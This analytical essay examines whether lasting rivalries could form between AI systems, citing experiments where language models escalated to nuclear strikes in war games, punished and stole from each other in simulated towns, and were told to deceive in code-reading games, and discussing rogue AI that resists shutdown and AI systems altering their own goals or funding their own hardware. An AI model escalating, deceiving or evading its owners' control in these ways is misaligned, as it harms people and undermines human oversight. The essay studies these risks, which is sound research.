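Nobody seems to have directly tested a long-lasting rivalry between language models. Such a test would need agents that can harm but not eliminate each other, many rounds of play, and a way to settle the conflict. Several experiments from 2026 partly meet these conditions, because their agents can survive an attack and continue to interact.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. An attack did not necessarily end a game, so the other side could respond.

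After a nuclear threat, alert or strike, the opposing model reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time, and after actions at or above the level of actual nuclear use, it did so 18 per cent of the time. Models de-escalated only by using less force, and none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

Most games ended quickly, even though this setup seems likely to produce endless conflict. One side knocked the other out in 18 or 19 of the 21 games (Payne's text and table differ), and a points balance decided the rest. No game could end in a stalemate, and the design gave the models reasons to take risks. For example, some leaders were told that their opportunity might not come again. The results are therefore better evidence about escalation in a crisis than about rivals who can't eliminate each other.

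One game did resemble a limited rivalry. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of GPT-5.2's highest moves was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Games with a fixed last turn probably exaggerate how reckless the models would be without one, and governments rarely know when a rivalry will end.

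According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that the older models GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 also escalated, sometimes suddenly, in a simulation with several nations.

### Does retaliation last?

Some experiments find little lasting retaliation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested an agent against an opponent scripted to break a pattern of cooperation in the sixth round. The agent retaliated, but resumed cooperating in the next round after the opponent made a conciliatory move. Because the researchers also scripted that move, this single controlled test shows that an agent can forgive, but not that two agents would end a conflict on their own.

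*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a public-goods game with punishment, much like the ones in which students started feuds. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, depending on model size. Revenge would normally produce a clear positive correlation.

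Agents can do a lot of damage without taking revenge. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents paid a fee to punish each other in a median of 97 per cent of runs. Contributions to the common fund also fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. The punishment may have discouraged cooperation, or the agents may have punished more because cooperation was already failing.

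The best evidence of lasting retaliation comes from much longer games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. All players in a game used the same model and were told that another round was very likely. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as memory grew longer. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but 21 per cent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with either length of memory.

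Liu and colleagues suggest that one stray defection sets off retaliation, and the record of both then stays in the agents' memory and encourages more defection. To test this, they replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds in one game with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the memory mattered more than its length. When they paired agents with memories of different lengths, the one with the longer memory usually cooperated less.

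Forgetting also helps to end conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because people no longer know who started it. The reason seems different for the language models. As their memories grew, they used fewer words about trust and cooperation, but about as many about risk and betrayal. They seem to have given less thought to what they could gain from cooperating, rather than become more suspicious.

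The models often cooperated less when they reasoned in writing before answering. With a long memory, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in one game when it answered directly, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. The kind of reasoning may matter too. After training on examples that emphasized the long term, Mistral-7B cooperated almost all the time in three of the four games. However, 98 per cent of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

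A low rate of cooperation could mean that both sides kept retaliating or that one kept exploiting the other, so it does not necessarily indicate a lasting feud. A defection also lost a player only a few points, and all the models in the study, including Mistral-7B, were open-weight. Larger and newer models may behave differently, as Llama-3.3-70B did in some games.

### Simulated towns

*Emergence World* (2026) is the simulation that looks most like a protracted conflict. Ten agents lived in a virtual town for up to 15 days and could govern themselves, commit crimes and die. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the company behind it ran five simulations, four with a single model and one with a mixture. Crime totals for four of the towns come from the team's own account, as quoted by IFLScience.

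| Town | Crimes | Agents at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | All ten alive |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683, still rising | All ten alive |
| Mixed models | 352 | Seven had died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | All dead |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All dead, because they neglected to keep themselves alive |

*Emergence World* describes "sustained conflict" in the Gemini town, where no agent eliminated another. The Grok town collapsed within four days, although both towns had about 46 crimes a day. The difference may be due to the kind of crime, since violence and arson dominated in the Grok town.

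Each town was run only once, so chance could account for much of the contrast. The crime totals also don't show whether the same agents kept attacking each other. A town where ten agents steal from whoever is nearest could have as many crimes as a town where two agents repeatedly attack each other, but only the second would have a rivalry.

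## Which features would carry over to rival AI systems

Today's AI systems run on computers that people own and can switch off. A company whose agents began a feud could stop all of them, much as Wikipedia's administrators can block a malfunctioning bot. Rival AI systems that cannot eliminate each other are therefore hypothetical, and the evidence about them is indirect.

Strong AI systems are hard to switch off because they run across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are experimenting with several layers of defence to detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines much cruder options for a rogue system that has already spread around the world, including a high-altitude electromagnetic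 pulse and a shutdown of the global internet. Either would do enormous damage to everyone else, so fear of the consequences could deter their use, much as it keeps India from trying to destroy Pakistan.

If two AI systems act for rival governments, the hostility belongs mostly to the governments, and the evidence on human rivalries applies fairly directly. It is much less clear what would happen if the systems pursued goals of their own and could pay for their own computers.

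### What it would mean to eliminate an AI system

An AI system has no single body to destroy. Its owner can run thousands of copies at once, or store its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and restart it years later.

It is hard to say how many opponents a group of AI copies amounts to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses this as a problem of legal liability, using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, they amount to one agent, and punishing only one achieves little. By the same reasoning, a thousand AI copies that share a goal are one opponent, and destroying 999 of them does not eliminate it.

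Other criteria for identifying an AI system suit other purposes. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running copy as a separate subject, which may be right for deciding whether deleting one is wrong, but a rival would gain little from deleting one. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes that a system persists only as long as it stays equally trustworthy. On that view, a system whose accuracy declines becomes a different one, but its rival would still face the same opponent.

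| Action against an AI system | What is left | Is the opponent eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one running copy | Other copies with the same goals | No |
| Cut off all its hardware | Stored weights | Only while nobody can restart it |
| Retrain every copy to have different goals | The same hardware, and perhaps the same name | Yes, if the training works |
| Destroy every copy and backup | Nothing | Yes, but the attacker may be unable to confirm it |

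The last row has no close human parallel. The Sri Lankan government could see in May 2009 that it had destroyed the Tamil Tigers, but an attacker could seldom be sure that an AI system had no hidden backup. This uncertainty might deter an attack, because a surviving copy could retaliate, or it might lead the attacker to destroy far more than it otherwise would.

However, a backup on a disk cannot fight. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI cannot run without computing power. A system with many copies might still be easy to eliminate if all the copies depended on a few data centres.

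### Shifting power

A state may attack a rival that is growing stronger, because it can't trust the rival to honour today's bargain later. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this would be a serious danger between people and AI systems with broadly human-level abilities and conflicting goals. AI performance improves fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI can speed up research on AI. People would therefore expect any bargain to get worse for them. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents may be able to keep the peace if power shifts gradually, since they can adjust the terms as they go, but sudden jumps are more dangerous.

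Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, because people could threaten to switch it off. A limited right to improve itself would make it stronger. Israel and Syria have the same difficulty with the Golan Heights, where a deal over the territory would also shift power between them.

Part of this argument weakens when both sides are AI systems, because both are improving and only their relative power matters. But fast growth magnifies small leads. A system three months ahead of its rival is about 9 per cent more capable if capability doubles every two years, but twice as capable if it doubles every three months. With growth that fast, the trailing system would have good reason to sabotage the leader before the gap widened, and the leader might soon be able to eliminate its rival.

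Shifting power would very likely cause conflict between AI systems, but it is much less likely to keep a conflict going for decades. India and Pakistan have long been unable to eliminate each other, but if two AI systems grew quickly and unevenly, one might become able to eliminate the other within a year. A long stalemate seems more plausible if growth slows or if both sides depend on the same limited supply of chips. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities to make war less likely. Such limits would probably do that, but they could also preserve a stalemate between two AI systems.

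### Credible commitment

States have no court that can enforce their promises, and in the earlier example of a separatist war, a binding promise would have prevented the fighting. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make binding promises without a court. A system could let its rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood what the system had committed itself to. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

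The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea in 2004. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because the opponent's program would then defect.

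Language models can already read simple programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models can presumably do better.

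In a second experiment, agents wrote their own programs and revised them after reading their opponent's previous program. The agents instructed to deceive attempted exploitation most often but did not score much higher than their opponents, which is mildly encouraging. However, these programs were all short and written in Python. The behaviour of a large neural network depends on billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the network will do.

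*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* concludes that AI systems may be no better than people at making credible promises. They could even be worse, since people evolved to cooperate and separately trained systems did not. To show how hard it can be to understand even a simple system, the essay cites the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have tried for years to emulate it and still mostly do not understand it. The essay suggests that early AI systems might be bad at commitment and that later ones, redesigned to be transparent, might be good at it.

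Until then, rivals could pay for a much more capable system to judge whether their promises were sincere. Unlike the guarantors in the civil wars Walter studied, this arbitrator would not need to use force, but it might cost more to run than the rivals would gain from trusting each other. A chain of trust would be cheaper. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, A and C can reach an agreement through B.

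A reader of the essay by Clifton and colleagues asked how an agent would know that it had received a true copy of its rival and not a fake. One of the authors agreed that the question was important but knew of no research that properly answered it. The author thought advanced systems might find a solution, but might also find new ways to deceive each other.

Even if an AI system showed its rival a genuine and honest copy of itself, other copies elsewhere could be preparing an attack. The ability to copy itself therefore makes a system's promises harder to trust, as well as making the system harder to eliminate. An inspector would have to know about every computer the system could use, so the owners of those computers might have to take part in the inspection.

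An AI system might also change its own goals in order to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. A system that had come to value a treaty for its own sake would not need a court to make it comply. But its rival would have to be able to observe the change, and the system might be able to change its goals again.

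Clifton and colleagues name three barriers of their own. A system could take so long to redesign itself to be transparent that it falls behind a rival. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves. And some systems may be so complex that checking them would always take too much computation.

Commitment problems would therefore probably carry over to the first rivalries between AI systems. We can't confidently say the same of much later systems, because nobody knows whether the technical obstacles are temporary.

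### Threats and incompatible demands

Better commitment is not always good for peace, because a system that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. A data thief who can guarantee to return the data if paid and destroy it if not will get paid more often. Clifton and colleagues warn that a modest improvement in commitment could increase total harm by encouraging more threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with little credibility makes ten threats, its targets refuse eight times, and it carries out one of the eight refused threats. If it becomes fully credible, it might make a hundred threats and be refused only twenty times, but it would carry out all twenty of those threats.

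Simple automatic devices make especially credible threats because others can easily understand them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions that the Soviet Union presumably built nuclear control systems that sensors alone could trigger. Such a device is credible because it can retaliate without a human decision, but this also means that there may be nobody to recognize a false alarm.

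Two systems can also commit to incompatible demands. If each binds itself to accept no less than 60 per cent of a prize before learning the other's demand, they will fight even though both have been honest. Clifton and colleagues point out that credibility and openness cannot fully remove this problem, since someone always has to commit without knowing what the other will do.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) offers a way to make such clashes less harmful. One example is based on the game of chicken, in which two players choose whether to dare or swerve. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, which is worth 5 to the one who dares, neither will accept a coin toss over who gets to dare, because the toss is worth only 3 on average. Players may therefore fail to agree on a compromise even if they can make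 binding agreements.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players write down their choices and bind themselves in advance to what follows. If both write "dare", a lottery decides what happens. To produce the payoff of −2, they need to crash only five times in twelve and swerve the rest of the time. In the other cases, the second player concedes, which produces 8 points in total, and the first player pays the second a share. The second player would never concede without that payment.

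No outcome is worse for either player than in the original game. Each payoff moves halfway toward 5, so the gains and losses from daring shrink in the same proportion and neither player has a new reason to dare. The two can therefore sign the agreement even if they disagree about who would have won. Some conflict remains but does less damage, so the agreement is a kind of formal model for limited hostility. It works only if the players can make binding commitments and pay each other, and if they play the paper version as they would have played the original.

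Another proposal is to redirect threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), the owner of an AI agent gives it an extra goal that the owner does not care about. The agent should respond to threats against this goal exactly as it responds to threats against things the owner values. An extortionist can then threaten the harmless target just as effectively, and the owner loses less if the extortionist carries out the threat. The researchers tried four ways of getting language models to respond like this, and found that extra training and a three-step procedure worked about equally well. The method could help against extortion, but not against a rival that simply wants to seize the owner's data centre.

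### Private information

States often begin a conflict without knowing how strong or determined the other side is, and usually learn by fighting. Goldstein argues that such ignorance would be especially common between people and AI. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. If both think the odds are even, each expects to get 40 per cent of the original value from fighting, so a peaceful deal could give each side that much and leave 20 per cent to share. But if one side puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and the other puts its own at 60, they expect 56 and 48 per cent, and no deal can give them both that much because the total is more than 100.

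Goldstein gives several reasons to expect this kind of disagreement. A score on a test of AI ability does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and no war between people and AI has taken place. AI reasoning is hard to interpret, and people and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may also refuse to believe that an AI system is an opponent at all.

The last two reasons matter less between AI systems. Two systems trained on similar data probably analyse evidence in similar ways, and neither is likely to dismiss the other as a mere tool. Copies of the same model might predict each other very well. But rival systems would still have no past wars to learn from, and each upgrade could make their knowledge of each other out of date. India and Pakistan have learned a good deal about each other in four wars, whereas an AI system that had fought its rival's previous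 version might know little about the new one.

AI systems could also have better ways to share information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) begins with a country that might prevent a war by proving that its army is strong. To prove this, it would have to admit inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences. Its opponent knows of two places where the weak point might be, but will not attack at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the opponent thinks the country is probably weak, it offers too little, and the two go to war.

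The solution is to disclose the information only to an opponent that has bound itself not to misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players able to do this can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes include efficient ones, so the two countries could avoid the war.

They also describe a program that could carry this out. It checks whether the other players' programs would disclose their information and cooperate with it, and if so it does the same. To keep the programs from checking each other forever, it sometimes discloses and cooperates without checking. An opponent can exploit this, but if the program skips the check 1 per cent of the time, cheating gains at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

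The proof depends on demanding assumptions. The players cannot disclose false information, and their programs actually control what they do. They start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and they can all observe a random signal nobody has manipulated. The proof shows only that an efficient outcome is possible, because many other outcomes are also stable, and some of them are wasteful. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no AI system or human institution was transparent enough to meet these conditions, and that independently trained systems might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

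Sharing a program could reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest that each system place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other fully but report only the agreed terms, and the box would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out anything else. Both sides would still have to trust the box and believe that the copies are genuine.

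Private information would probably still cause conflicts between AI systems, at least early on. AI systems seem more likely than governments to be able to remove it, because they might be able to let a rival examine a copy of themselves, which a government can't do with its cabinet. Both judgments are tentative, since the first rests on analogy and the second on a proof about idealized players.

### Recognized limits on force

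According to Schelling, limits on force hold best when both sides can easily recognize them. Goldstein argues that people and AI would have few such limits in common. An AI system may have no civilians for people to spare in return for it sparing theirs. It may also have no territory with a border, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Biological weapons are useless against it, so the two sides could not trade restraint in using them.

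Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. A recognized limit can give both sides that much confidence.

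Two AI systems would be more alike. Both would have data centres, power supplies and backups, so each could offer to spare the same kinds of assets. For instance, they might disrupt each other's operations but agree never to destroy stored weights. Goldstein also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for a published "price list" stating in advance what an attacker would lose for each attack. Such a list would be easier to draw up for two systems with similar assets than for a city and a computing cluster.

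But a limit is of little use if nobody can tell who crossed it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who was behind the attack. Israel and Hezbollah could end an exchange by matching an attack because each knew who had fired. If an AI system could not identify its attacker, it might retaliate against the wrong party or suspect its rival of causing every malfunction. Agents can also damage each other's work repeatedly without hostile intent, as the Wikipedia bots did.

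Limits may be even harder to maintain among many systems. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single AI with an incentive for confrontation would be enough to rule out an entirely peaceful equilibrium, because the others would have to react to it. The conjecture is unproven, and it predicts only some conflict, which could still be limited.

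Rival AI systems could probably develop limits on force, but they would have no armistice line or taboo on nuclear weapons to start from. Early limits would therefore be less reliable than those between established rivals such as North and South Korea. Confidence in this judgment is moderate for cyberattacks and lower for physical attacks, which are usually easier to see and trace.

### Developers and hosts as patrons

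Outside support has allowed weak actors to survive in Transnistria and, for a time, in Nagorno-Karabakh. An AI system's patrons would be the developers who maintain it, the companies that host it and the governments that protect them. It could depend on them more than any rebel group depends on its own patrons, because it stops running as soon as it loses all its hosts. The Tamil Tigers, by contrast, survived for almost twenty years without India's support.

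A host could therefore end a conflict that the systems could not end. If both rivals rented computers from the same company, the company could threaten to switch both off unless they stopped. It might not want to, since it would be earning money from both. If the hosts were in rival countries, each government might protect the system on its own territory, and neither system could then be eliminated without a conflict between states. This is one of the more plausible ways AI systems could end up in a long stalemate.

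This dependence might weaken if AI systems could own property. Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, owned by people but run by AI, that could hold money, make contracts and buy its own computing power. They intend this to make AI easier to hold responsible, since a court could seize the company's assets and every company would have an identifiable human owner. But a system with its own income could also spread its copies among many hosts and would depend less on any one of them, much as income from cocaine made the FARC more independent.

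The role of patrons is the feature most certain to carry over, as long as AI systems need computers that others own. Rivals would try to persuade or threaten the owners of each other's computers, as states have pressured the sponsors of rebels. The main doubt is how long the systems would need owners who could refuse them.

### Publics and leaders

Leaders sometimes continue a rivalry because voters, generals or supporters would punish them for a failed peace offer. An AI system has no office to lose, but if it acts for a government or company, its owners do, and they could order it to continue a conflict that it would otherwise settle. Goldstein fears that politicians could blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict with it as a diversion. That conflict would be between people and AI, not between AI systems, and even among states the evidence that leaders gain from diversionary conflicts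 is mixed.

An AI system with no public could still have preferences that make peace difficult. Clifton and colleagues describe two extreme cases. A spiteful agent values harm to its opponent for its own sake, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Conflict may not leave such an agent worse off by its own preferences, so better information and binding promises would not end it. They think these extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would still leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

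Training could accidentally produce a preference for harming others. Suppose developers test two systems against each other and keep the one with the higher score. An action that lowers a system's own score by one point and its opponent's by three puts it two points further ahead. Over many rounds, the developers would unintentionally select systems that harm others even when doing so lowers their own scores. A system could also learn vengefulness from human data. Clifton and colleagues recommend finding and removing training conditions that reward harm to others.

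An AI system might have internal politics. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers of their proposed companies to delegate work to other agents and check whether those agents share the managers' goals. Agents that do not share them might obstruct a settlement, much as hardliners within a government do.

Publics and leaders would almost certainly matter a great deal for AI systems under human control. For independent systems, this human influence would probably disappear, but their training might have a similar effect. There is very little evidence about how strong that effect would be.

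### Exhaustion and generational change

Some wars end because both sides run short of soldiers, money or patience. An AI system does not get tired or grieve, and it can replace a lost copy in minutes if it has somewhere to run it, but it can still run out of money and hardware. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, fighting brings peace closer by using up resources. The same could happen between two systems that destroyed each other's data centres faster than they could rebuild them. If their losses were mostly software, though, the fighting might never do enough damage to make them stop. A hurting stalemate also requires each side to find the deadlock painful, and a system that cared only about winning might put up with losses that a government could not.

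Human rivalries may also soften when people who remember the worst of the fighting retire or die. New versions of an AI system can replace old ones within months, so this change could happen much faster. Developers could leave out records of past attacks when they train a successor. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, language models often cooperated more when they were given less information about the past, although this did not hold for every model.

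An AI system's records need not fade. A successor could inherit a list of every attack, or its predecessor could train it to pursue the same quarrel. Someone could also restart a ten-year-old copy with its goals and memories unchanged, and it would have no record of the conflict ending if that had happened in the meantime.

Exhaustion would probably do less to end rivalries between AI systems than rivalries between people, particularly if the systems could earn money while they fought. Generational change could shorten or prolong these rivalries, depending mainly on who controls the training of new versions. These predictions are low-confidence because nobody has observed a conflict between AI systems that lasted through several generations of models.

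### Speed of action

Past crises have often left time for someone to step in. In 1996, President Clinton and his envoy telephoned Athens and Ankara while the Greek and Turkish navies faced each other. In 2024, Hezbollah waited almost four weeks to retaliate for the killing of its commander. Goldstein warns that AI systems may decide so fast that people have to rush their own decisions and make more mistakes.

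If both sides were AI systems, neither would have to wait for a slower opponent, but human mediators would have trouble keeping up. Two systems that traded one attack a second would complete 3,600 exchanges during a mediator's hour-long phone call. If each attack were even slightly larger than the last, a minor incident could become a major one before anyone had identified its cause.

Rival AI systems could negotiate as quickly as they fight. They might compare thousands of possible settlements in the time diplomats need to arrange a meeting, and stop an exchange before it did much harm, so a fast conflict need not be destructive. Much depends on whether the systems agreed on a way to communicate before the crisis and whether their owners have authorized them to make concessions.

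An AI system can attack a network in seconds, but building a data centre or a power station takes months or years. A rivalry between AI systems might therefore alternate between short bursts of conflict and long periods of rebuilding. The usual thresholds for an enduring rivalry, six disputes and twenty years, would fit this pattern badly, because two systems could have far more than six disputes in an afternoon and might not exist in a recognizable form twenty years later.

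Speed is the feature most likely to differ between AI and human rivalries, at least in cyberspace. Faster exchanges would probably make accidental escalation more likely in the early years, when the systems had few agreed procedures for stopping. Developers could reduce this risk by building in delays, for example by requiring a person to approve any retaliation. But each developer would worry that a rival without such a delay could strike first, so they would need a way to verify that both sides had adopted one.
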